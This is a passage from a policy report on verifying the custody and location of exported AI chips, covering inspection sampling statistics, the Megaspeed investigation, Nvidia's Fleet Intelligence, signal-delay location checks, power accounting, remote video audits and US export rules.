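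For 100,000 GPUs and a 5% chance of missing them all, the formula gives these results:

| GPUs missing | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 298 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 32 | 8,936 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

The number of checks needed depends mostly on the share of GPUs missing, not the size of the fleet. At a site with 10,000 GPUs, finding a loss of 1% takes 294 checks, almost as many as at a site ten times larger. Sampling therefore suits treaty verification better than export enforcement. An export regulator would have to check about one GPU in 11 to find a loss the size of the 32-chip Atlanta shipment in a fleet of 100,000.

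**Sampling whole servers.** Once inspectors have connected to a server, challenging all eight of its GPUs takes little longer than challenging one. They can therefore draw their sample from the 12,500 servers instead of the 100,000 GPUs. The number of servers they need depends on how someone removed the GPUs:

| How 1,000 GPUs went missing | Servers to check |
|---|---|
| 125 whole servers are gone | 295 |
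| One GPU is gone from each of 1,000 servers | 36, if inspectors check every GPU inside |

A cheat who knew that inspectors would check only 36 servers would take whole servers, and would have about a 70% chance of escaping notice. The inspectors should therefore plan to check 295. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* makes a similar assumption about nuclear material, that an operator empties as few items as possible.

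Checking every GPU in those 295 servers is still worthwhile. If 125 servers have each lost one GPU, this gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whereas checking 298 GPUs drawn individually gives only a 31% chance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that smugglers in some cases removed GPUs from servers after an inspection.

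The calculation treats all servers as equally important. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that the formula then in common use at the IAEA assumed that all items in a group had the same weight, which was seldom quite true. A data centre may keep four-year-old GPUs beside new ones that are far more powerful. Inspectors could draw a separate sample for each GPU model and tolerate a smaller loss of the newest.

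The figures hold only if every server has the same chance of selection. If guards keep the inspectors out of one room, a clean result in the other rooms is no evidence about the closed room.

The test must also expose a missing GPU whenever that GPU is selected for a check. If a substitute passes half the time, the chance of detecting none of the 1,000 missing GPUs in 298 checks rises from 5% to about 22%, and inspectors would need about 600 checks to bring it back to 5%. If substitutes always pass, for example because someone has copied the device keys, inspectors won't detect the missing GPUs however many checks they make.

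Even with perfect tests, a sample with no failures can only put an upper limit on the number of missing GPUs. After 298 successful checks, an inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1,000 GPUs are missing, but a few hundred could still be missing. NAPPO, a plant-protection organisation, likewise states in its guidance on inspecting shipments that sampling can never prove that a pest is absent.

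Repeated visits help if the GPUs stay missing. A sample of 298 GPUs has only a 26% chance of detecting a loss of 100. With a new sample every three months, the chance rises to about 70% after a year and 91% after two.

### Staff, records and return requests

Suppose a two-person team takes ten minutes to check a server. Five teams could check 295 servers in about ten hours. Making 2,950 separate checks would take them about 12 working days, and the operator would have to keep moving work around for them throughout.

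*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive, labour-intensive and costly, and recommends them mainly for high-risk exports. These ratings are judgements rather than the results of tests or a cost model. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but according to the paper, this would probably still leave the agency short of resources.

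Private auditors could do some of the work if BIS set up a way to accredit them. Server makers already make some checks. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell in 2024 to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. A seller has an interest in finding no problems, so a regulator would have more reason to trust an auditor the seller did not choose.

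Better records would make each visit more useful. Export licences and filings show BIS how many chips a company has received in total, but not what is at each site today. BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs. Data centres approved as Data Center Validated End Users must already keep them and report every six months. BIS could extend this duty to other buyers.

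The paper also proposes random return requests. BIS would keep a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners, and BIS or an auditor would choose chips at random. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send each chip by an established carrier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip and send it back. The short deadline would make it hard to retrieve a chip from China in time.

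The embassies would need secure storage and people trained to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. BIS could start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. It could also lend owners replacement chips from a reserve.

If the owner of one of the NVL72 racks described earlier is asked for one chip, they might have to send a whole module, because the GPUs are on modules with a CPU. Removing the module would also break the server's seal.

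The paper cites a study at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which found that about 0.45% of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs needed physical replacement each year. This is only about five GPUs a year, so the rate is uncertain, and newer models may differ. In a fleet of 100,000, the same rate would mean about 450 replacements a year, compared with 5,000 at the 5% rate used in the earlier example. If each return to the maker took 30 days, about 37 GPUs would be away at any time. An operator that said 400 GPUs were away for repair at once would have to explain a failure rate about ten times higher.

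### The Megaspeed dispute

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that became one of Nvidia's main customers in Southeast Asia. It imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to customs data cited by Thairath Online. US officials noticed that its imports did not match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed, and began to investigate whether some of the chips had gone to China. Megaspeed denies diverting any.

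Nvidia visited 12 facilities that Megaspeed used in three countries, which belonged to eight different companies. It sent the results to BIS, and in mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, describes two problems with this account:

- Trade records showed that Nvidia's figures left out about 50,000 chips that Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners. In December 2025, Nvidia said that it had checked more warehouses and that the missing hardware was there, but declined to say how many chips it had found.
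- Two of the eight data-centre operators said that they did not have Megaspeed's hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this.

Huang told Bloomberg in late October 2026 that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its GPUs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe*. His Senate testimony in December was more qualified: he said that Nvidia's staff had at some point got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and that Nvidia's general counsel had then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

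Both statements could be true if Nvidia checked the boxes later. But outsiders cannot add up the counts themselves without the number of chips in the extra warehouses.

A senator at the hearing said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on the list in June 2025, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*. Yet Hindustan Times reports that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300 processors that November. These processors may have come from earlier orders or from another seller. A custody log would record the outgoing custodian for each one and when it left the factory.

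Incomplete evidence from Indonesia casts doubt on Nvidia's account. Police who searched a site of Megaspeed's local subsidiary in early 2026 found unused server racks and no GPUs, according to an unnamed official quoted in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed shipping records showing that the subsidiary had imported Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026. The GPUs could have been at another site.

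Megaspeed says inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no violations, according to NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, though Nvidia and the US Justice Department are still investigating. In November 2026, the United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, which stops it from buying advanced chips without a licence, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. The identity of the Malaysian customer in Gigabyte's account and the rack's route to Shanghai are not public, so the rack's discovery there does not establish whether Megaspeed diverted anything.

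Whatever happened to the chips, the gap of 50,000 shows how much an inspection depends on its list. If 50,000 of 136,000 GPUs were absent, seven random checks from a complete list would have about a 95% chance of finding one. But if the list omitted those 50,000, inspectors could check every GPU on it and find nothing wrong. They should therefore compare the total in the log with the manufacturer's enrolments and the server makers' sales before they choose any GPUs to check.

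The two operators' denials suggest another safeguard. A data-centre operator that rents space to a cloud company could sign for every server that enters or leaves its building, as a buyer does for a delivery.

### Explaining the differences

Inspectors should expect differences even at an honest site. The following table covers the main kinds:

| Difference | Possible innocent cause | Evidence that would help to resolve it |
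|---|---|---|
| Missing: in the log but not found | The server is away for repair | A signed receipt from the repairer, followed by an attestation there |
| Unlogged: found but not in the log | The owner bought it before the log began | An attestation, and the maker's record of the sale |
| Duplicated: one identity in two places | A clerk entered the same server twice | Simultaneous challenges at both places |
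| Wrong place: found somewhere other than where the log puts it | A technician moved it and forgot to record the move | Camera footage, work orders and shipping records |
| Broken seal | A technician had to open the server in an emergency | Attestations and hardware fingerprints for every GPU inside, and camera footage |
| Clerical error: a detail in the entry is wrong | Someone swapped two digits in a serial number | A device certificate that matches the entry |

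An operator may offer to produce a missing server the next day. A successful attestation would then show that the server exists and that the operator can get hold of it, but not where it was overnight. The inspectors should also ask to see footage from the loading dock.

If one identity appears in two places, the inspectors need to find out whether there are two machines. If a clerk made a mistake, there is only one machine, and the other place will be empty or contain something else. If machines in both places answer the same challenge, the inspectors can unplug the network cables to rule out a relay, then use hardware fingerprints recorded before sale to look for the original chip.

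A server found two racks from its recorded position may need only a corrected entry, while one found in another country may be evidence of a crime. For the Shanghai rack, the useful evidence would be the signed entry for its last transfer, because it would identify the custodian who has to explain what happened to it afterwards.

Inspectors should accept "clerical error" as an explanation only when other evidence confirms which machine the entry describes, because almost any discrepancy can be explained that way. If two digits of a printed serial number are swapped but the device key matches, they can settle the matter in minutes. If the GPU also no longer works, so its key can't be checked, the case should stay open until the manufacturer has examined it.

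The workload depends on how carefully staff keep the log. If one GPU entry in 200 contained a harmless mistake, a check of 295 eight-GPU servers would find about 12 mistakes. Inspectors could measure the actual rate during their first few visits and use it to decide how much time to allow. A site that has three times as many errors as before deserves a longer visit, even if each error has a plausible explanation.

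A single unexplained missing GPU is hard to interpret. If it is the only one in a sample of 298 from a fleet of 100,000, the best estimate is that about 340 are missing, but the 95% confidence interval runs from fewer than 10 to more than 1,800. The inspectors should enlarge the sample by continuing down the list of tickets. They must keep s secret until they have finished, because the operator could otherwise calculate which servers come next.

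## Checking from a distance between inspections

If inspectors visit a data centre every three months, an operator could sell a server the day after they leave, and nobody would look for it until the next visit. Remote checks can shorten this gap. A verifier can challenge GPUs over the network and use the response times to estimate how far away they are. The verifier can also compare the site's electricity use with what its declared machines would use, and direct staff through the building by live video.

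### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers its customers some of these checks. Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring data-centre GPUs, became generally available in May 2026. An operator installs a program called an agent on each server. The agent collects data such as temperature, power use and errors, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia publishes its source code so that operators can see what it collects.

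The agent also requests an attestation from each GPU, daily or on demand, and Nvidia's attestation service returns a pass or a fail. This works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper, even though the H100's hardware supports attestation. For a Hopper server, a verifier who relies on the service has only the host software's reports, which the operator could falsify.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They will use it to show the identity and location of their GPUs in BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg, an earlier rule applied only to companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become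 official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to its chips.

Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for companies that fail to comply with the new requirement, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. It has also not given a start date or explained how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

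Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but it may be able to attest far fewer, because that total may include Hopper and older GPUs. For comparison, Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips.

NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* lists the data that a customer can download. It covers some parts of a custody log well and others not at all:

| Part of a custody log | What the inventory report contains |
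|---|---|
| Hardware identifiers | Serial numbers, and an ID for each GPU and machine |
| Parent assembly | The GPUs in each machine, but not its position in a rack |
| Place | A site label, city, coordinates and public network address |
| Attestation result | The result and time of the last check, with details for each GPU |
| Dates | When the machine joined the service and when it was removed |
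| Custodians | No earlier or later holders, and no signatures from them |
| Physical seals | Nothing |
| Earlier events | No shipments, receipts, repairs or resales |

The operator's agent supplies the site label, according to Nvidia's *Inventory*. The coordinates may depend less on the operator, because The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that the software estimates location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's description of the report does not explain how the service calculates the coordinates, or whether the GPU itself signs the reply that the servers time. If the GPU does not sign it, a host in Malaysia could answer the timed messages and pass on attestations from a GPU in China.

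Customers can download the report with NVIDIA's signature covering both the data and the time of generation, and NVIDIA's *Reports* explains how a regulator can check the signature. But customers can filter a report by site, group or tag before downloading it, so a validly signed report may omit part of the fleet. The regulator should compare the number of machines in the report with the number in the custody log.

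Nvidia does not publish these signatures in a transparency log, so an operator could download reports every day and show a regulator only the favourable ones. A custody log could prevent this if the operator had to record the hash of a complete report in it at a fixed time each day, because the regulator could then see a missing hash as easily as a failed check.

### Location by signal delay

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate a GPU. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) explains that the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and that an operator can fake them. Measuring how long a signed reply takes to arrive avoids both problems.

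A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the GPU a nonce and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The reply has to travel both ways, so the greatest possible distance is

distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km/s

A round trip of 10 milliseconds gives a distance of ½ × 0.010 s × 200,000 km/s = 1,000 km. The GPU is probably closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. Each millisecond spent signing the reply also adds 100 km to the estimate.

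If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a GPU in 10 milliseconds, the GPU cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A data centre 150 km from a prohibited country is harder to check. If the landmark is next to the data centre, the reply has to arrive within 1.5 milliseconds to show that the GPU is outside the prohibited country.

An operator can easily delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the GPU is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away. Mulligan suggests treating an unusually wide range of possible locations as a warning sign, though there can be an honest reason for it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a device could delay its replies so that they confirm only that it is in the permitted region. The parties should agree in advance on the longest acceptable delay for each site.

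*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that operators could also shorten delays by using private fibre links. This matters if a verifier has assumed that signals take the usual slow routes across the internet. With a radio link, the hardware could be farther away than the fibre formula allows, because radio waves in air travel about 50% faster than light in glass. To allow for both, the verifier would have to use the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the 1,000 km in the example to 1,500 km. An attacker who controlled a landmark server could falsify its measurements.

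**The cost of a slow identity test.** A thief who extracted a GPU's device key could leave a decoy near the landmark server to sign replies. Tee and Happel therefore propose timing a hardware fingerprint instead of a signature. Their fingerprint takes 2.9 seconds to run, and they warn that any inconsistency in this time could hide the extra delay from moving the GPU. They do not report how much it varies. If it varied by 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, or

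½ × 0.029 × 200,000 = 2,900 km

This is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. An operator might also speed up the test, for example by overclocking the GPU. Finishing 5% early would save 145 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 14,500 km.

If a quick signature measured distance and a separate fingerprint checked identity, the decoy could answer the timed challenge while the original GPU produced the fingerprint from another country. The fingerprint itself would have to be timed, and its timing would have to be consistent to within one millisecond to keep the added uncertainty in distance below 100 km. Until someone develops such a test, fingerprints are more useful to inspectors at the site.

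In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay measured delays to rented GPUs using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measurement devices with registered locations. For a B200, 169 devices returned measurements. Alpay and Alpay discarded one because its reply time was physically impossible for its registered location. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The closest device received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which corresponds to a distance of 79 km.

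The result for a V100 was less precise, at 270 km, because the nearest device was farther away. Both tests rejected all 11 false locations tried. Alpay and Alpay also measured delays from the rented machine to public landmarks, but this weaker method placed the machine only within 3,168 km of one landmark. It could not rule out Reykjavik for a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia.

These trials show that ordinary internet equipment can locate a cooperative host to within a few hundred kilometres, and sometimes much less. They are weaker evidence about dishonest operators, because the devices timed replies from the host's network port, not from the GPU. An operator could have put an ordinary computer in the approved building. Alpay and Alpay argue that combining the location with the GPU's fingerprint would expose a substitute, but the fingerprint was not part of the timed reply.

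Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The firmware work might cost less than $1 million. A demonstration on H100s used existing Google cloud servers, so a verifier might not need to build new ones. This approach could also meet the requirements of the Chip Security Act, a proposed US law on locating exported AI chips.

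Even a correct location does not show who is using a GPU. A customer in a prohibited country could rent a GPU in an approved building. A custody log would list only the cloud company, because the customer never takes custody of the hardware. A regulator would also need the cloud company's rental records to identify its customers.

### Power accounting

Power accounting compares the electricity that a declared fleet should use with what the site actually uses. The expected power is

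P = k × (n × g + r)

where n is the number of running GPUs, g is their average power, r is the power used by other computing equipment, and k allows for cooling and electrical losses.

A hypothetical site has 40,000 GPUs that use an average of 1 kilowatt each. If other equipment uses 20 megawatts and k is 1.25, the site should use 1.25 × (40 + 20) = 75 megawatts. A reading of 85 megawatts would leave 10 megawatts unexplained. Each GPU accounts for about 1.9 kilowatts, including its share of other equipment and cooling, so about 5,300 unlogged GPUs could explain the difference.

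The verifier has to allow for errors in every part of this estimate:

| Assumed error | Effect on the expected total |
|---|---|
| 10% in the average power of a GPU | 5 MW |
| 5% in the power of other equipment | 1.25 MW |
| 0.03 in k | 1.8 MW |

If these errors are independent, they combine to √(5² + 1.25² + 1.8²), or about 5.5 megawatts, which is 7% of the total and enough to hide about 2,900 GPUs. The real margin would depend on the site, and the verifier would have to measure it over several months of normal work. With a margin near 7%, power accounting could help find a large hidden cluster but not a few dozen smuggled chips.

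Most of the error comes from the workload, because an idle GPU uses much less power than a busy one. An operator could conceal extra GPUs by claiming that its declared ones were working harder than they were, or conceal the sale of some GPUs by saying the missing ones were idle. Fleet Intelligence records each GPU's power use, but the data passes through the operator's own servers. Electricity from a generator on the site could also bypass the supplier's meter, so the verifier needs to know about every power source.

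A short test could reduce the margin. At a random time, the verifier asks the operator to pause all declared GPUs in one hall for a minute. If the hall also contains unlogged GPUs, either they keep running and the remaining power use is too high, or the operator pauses them too and the drop is too large. However, the pause could interrupt a training run across the whole site, so operators would probably accept it only a few times a year.

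### Directed video

Boxed servers do not respond to challenges or draw power, but staff can show them to an auditor by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes walkthroughs in which an employee carries the camera and the auditor decides where to go. This prevents staff from choosing what to film, as one defendant in the Supermicro case allegedly did.

An operator might replace the live video feed with AI-generated video. To make this harder, the auditor can ask for unexpected actions, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. The auditor should also control the encrypted connection, and the camera should have its own certificate. Even so, the paper rates the effectiveness of live video as medium and that of a visit as high.

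Video can also help connect a machine with its identity. The auditor could ask staff to unplug one server's network cable on camera, then check that the GPUs recorded at that position, and no others, stop responding. The auditor could also choose a few boxed servers and ask staff to power them on on camera.

### Putting remote results in the log

Whoever makes a remote check should sign a separate log entry for the result. The result is evidence for or against the server's latest custody entry, so it should not overwrite the place or custodian recorded there.

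| Check | What to record | What the result does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU identities, nonce, result, and the software and reference values used | Where the GPUs are |
| Signal delay | The landmark's location, the signed reply, the round-trip time and the greatest possible distance | Which building the GPU is in |
| Power | The meter readings' hash, the period, the expected total and its margin of error | Which machines used the power |
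| Video | The hash of the recording, the camera's certificate and the auditor's requests | Anything out of view |
| No reply | The last successful reply, later attempts and the operator's explanation | Why the machine is silent |

The log entry for a signal-delay check should contain the measured time as well as a conclusion such as "in Malaysia". If a landmark's registered location later turns out to be wrong, as with the device that Alpay and Alpay discarded, the verifier can recalculate the distance.

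Daily checks on a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would produce 36.5 million attestation results a year, compared with about 62,500 ordinary custody entries at the rate in the earlier eight-GPU example. To keep the log manageable, the verifier could combine each site's daily results in a Merkle tree and log only the root. Failures and missing replies would still get separate entries. The tree should include every GPU that should be at the site according to the log, so that nobody can hide a missing one by leaving it out of the batch.

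### When a machine does not reply

A server may stop replying because someone has stolen it, but also because it has crashed, lost its network connection or gone for repair. Monitoring software can fail too. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes describe a bug, fixed in version 1.4, in which one undetected GPU stopped the agent from sending the first inventory data for the whole machine. Before the fix, one faulty GPU could make an honest operator's server seem to be missing.

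Fleet Intelligence records when each machine last made contact. Operators can also set it to remove machines automatically after a chosen period offline. This option is off by default, and removed machines still appear in inventory reports. A custody log should treat such a removal as unresolved, because it shows only that the machine has been out of contact.

Servers still in storage need a different rule, since they have never sent an attestation. Each receipt entry could include a date by which the owner expects to install the server. If that date passes without a first attestation, the owner would have to explain the delay and show the server's box on video. Otherwise, a smuggler could describe missing servers as "not yet installed" for years.

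For installed servers, the verifier has to decide how long a silence can last before it justifies a visit. The answer depends on how often honest servers go silent and for how long. As an illustration, suppose that a fleet of 12,500 eight-GPU servers has 25,000 innocent silences a year, or two per server. In 95% of cases the cause is a brief fault, lasting 12 hours on average. The other 5% are repairs, lasting seven days on average. If the lengths follow an exponential distribution, the number of silences longer than t days is

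23,750 × e^(−2t) + 1,250 × e^(−t/7)

The last column below assumes that the log already explains nine out of ten repairs:

| Silence before a visit | False alarms a year, with no explanations in the log | False alarms a year, with most repairs logged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4,300 | 3,300 |
| 3 days | 870 | 140 |
| 7 days | 460 | 46 |
| 14 days | 170 | 17 |
| 30 days | 17 | 2 |

A stolen server never comes back online, so a longer threshold only delays discovery of the theft, unless someone uses a copied key to answer in the server's place. The delay still matters because a thief who took one server a day would have 56 GPUs after a week and 112 after two. Even a three-day threshold might be too slow to stop the first server from leaving the country by air.

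Since brief faults are common and visits are expensive, the response should become stronger as the silence continues:

- After one day, the system automatically asks the operator for an explanation and logs the answer.
- After seven days without a supported explanation, an auditor asks to see the server by directed video.
- After 14 days, inspectors visit unless the server has replied or the video has settled the matter.
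- If more than 1% of a site's servers are silent for over two days and nobody can confirm an outage, inspectors visit immediately.

If most repairs are logged, this would require about 46 video calls a year and at most 17 visits for single servers across the whole fleet. Unrelated faults would rarely cause a false alarm under the rule for groups. Under the same assumptions, a site with 1,250 servers would have an average of about 0.2 unexplained silences longer than two days at any time, so 13 at once would almost certainly have a common cause. If the cause was a power cut, the electricity supplier can confirm it.

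Operators can trigger fewer of these alarms by reporting maintenance in advance. NVIDIA (2026) already requires this of cloud partners that supply it with computing, and also requires machine IDs that stay the same when machines go offline for service. But a repair report should not suspend the alarm indefinitely, because a thief could file one. The repairer's signature or directed video should still confirm where the server is.

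## Who requires such records, and who should keep them

A contract, law or treaty must give inspectors the right to enter a data centre and a verifier the right to demand signed replies from its GPUs. Nvidia uses its position as a supplier to make neoclouds run Fleet Intelligence. In the United States, the relevant law is mostly the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces. These regulations still apply to advanced chips abroad, so a foreign owner may need American permission to resell them.

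### What American export law has asked for

Part 762 of the U.S. Export Administration Regulations requires exporters to keep the documents from each transaction, generally for five years. The documents show what an exporter shipped and to whom, but not where the servers are now. A company that keeps digital copies in place of the originals must use a system that records changes to them. This is a form of tamper evidence, but the company runs the system itself.

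BIS asked more of one group of buyers. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) contains the rule that created the Data Center Validated End User, a foreign data centre that BIS had approved in advance so that suppliers did not need a licence for each shipment. BIS expected about ten applications. Every January and July, an approved data centre had to report:

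- its current inventory of the controlled hardware it had received
- when the hardware arrived, and who received it
- how it was using its computing power
- who its customers were, and what they were doing with it.

BIS could review the records on site. The data centre could move hardware to another of its own approved locations in the same country, but not to another company.

These reports would have supplied several fields of a custody log, but a half-yearly inventory shows only what a data centre holds on two dates a year. If the data centre secretly sold 50 servers in February and bought 50 similar ones in June, its July total would match January's. The reporting rule did not explicitly require the inventory to identify each chip.

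In January 2025, BIS rewrote the programme as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The new conditions, in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, came much closer to a custody log:

| Condition in the supplement | Nearest part of a custody log |
|---|---|
| A half-yearly account of the chips at each facility, including losses, failures, relocations and resales | The place field, and entries for repair, resale and destruction |
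| A shipment plan with "a positive chain of custody", anti-tampering measures and an inspection on arrival | Shipment and receipt entries, with seal readings |
| Hardware and software that detect and defeat tampering | Physical seals and attestation |
| Disposal procedures that BIS could verify | A witnessed destruction entry |
| Five years of records, open to BIS | A copy of the log for the regulator |

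A company could have met these conditions with physical seals and a signed, time-stamped log. The supplement mentions neither and left the shipment plan to the data centre and its chip supplier. An accredited outside assessor had to certify each site's security every year, but that certificate covers the site's procedures and would not by itself show that nobody had rewritten an old log entry.

Some of the rules also gave companies a reason to falsify their records. BIS capped the computing power that some approved companies could have in each country. By the end of 2026, the cap would have allowed each company roughly 270,000 H100s per country. Chips that a company had lost, resold or declared broken did not count toward the cap, so a company at its limit could have made room for a new GPU by reporting a working one as dead. With a custody log, the chip maker would have to receive the dead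 GPU and sign for it.

None of this is in force any more. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes the inventory logs and half-yearly reports as existing duties, but a new BIS rule removed the Data Center Validated End User authorization on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and says nobody ever enforced that rule. The requirement for a positive chain of custody was therefore in the regulations for 22 months without anyone finding out how well companies could meet it.

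Under a narrower requirement from January 2026, a qualified independent laboratory must review every shipment of chips sold to China under license before it leaves the United States (Federal Register, 2026). While it has the chips, the laboratory could also attest them and sign a log entry, which would give the log a witness that is not a party to the sale. The requirement covers only exports that the government has allowed, so it does not address smuggling.

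### The remote-access rule

The November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, deals with customers in restricted countries who rent GPUs remotely. A custody log does not record these customers because they never take custody of the hardware.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. Data centres that share work as a single system count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's GPUs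 among several buildings.

The rule calls for new records, mostly about customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

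Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says these reports must contain detailed product information. If that information includes serial numbers, BIS could match the reports to shipment entries in a log.

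Customer records and custody records would be more useful together. Suppose an operator says it rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company, just under the threshold. A regulator who has only the rental contract cannot tell whether the operator also lets that customer use another 2,000 GPUs. A complete hardware log would show that those GPUs exist, and the operator would have to say who was using them.

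The rule also covers some changes of use. If a data centre starts to provide a prohibited amount of computing power with chips it already owns, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs its permission, even if the data centre's owner had no part in importing the chips. A custody log would not record this change unless operators added an entry for it. That entry should be separate from the custody entries, since the custodian and the place remain the same.

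It is uncertain how much of the rule will survive. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing power, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it that authority, but Congress has not passed it. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already serve restricted customers above the threshold have until about 17 February to get a licence. A duty to log the chips themselves would probably be easier to defend in court, because chips are goods and BIS has always regulated the export of goods. BIS could make a custody log a condition of licences for the five countries, much as it did with the laboratory check for China.

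Other governments are starting to ask for hardware records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could use those two figures to attempt the power accounting described earlier.

### The Chip Security Act

Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* summarises the version of the US bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would require the Commerce Department to set up location verification for exported advanced AI chips and to study further safeguards against theft, misuse and unauthorised transfer. Chip makers would have to report credible information that someone may have diverted their products.

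The bill was not yet law as of 5 December 2026. Its sponsors had attached it to the annual defence bill, and the Senate's version already included it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final text. Congressional leaders had not yet released that text, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

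The Act would provide regular evidence for one field in a custody log, the hardware's location. BIS would also learn sooner when a chip maker suspected a diversion. A location reading could show that a GPU is in Malaysia, but investigators would need the signed transfer records to learn which company has it and how it got there.

### Proposals for agreements between states

Under American law, private companies report to the US government. Three proposals from 2025 would instead have countries report to each other or to a shared body. The proposals differ in how much hardware each country would have to record.

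| Proposal | What it would record | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | The chain of custody for a sample of chips, along with declared data centres and their use | The other states in the agreement |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | All chips in groups above a small size, and the sites that hold them | A technical body that the member states set up |
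| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Chips, components and users throughout the supply chain, in a global registry | Independent verifiers |

Baker and colleagues' sampling method burdens chip owners the least. As shown earlier, inspectors need to check only about 300 chips to have a good chance of detecting a 1% loss. But inspectors should choose the sample long after the chips have left the factory, because a state that knew which chips would be checked could look after those and divert others. Every chip therefore needs a record from the start, even though inspectors will look up very few.

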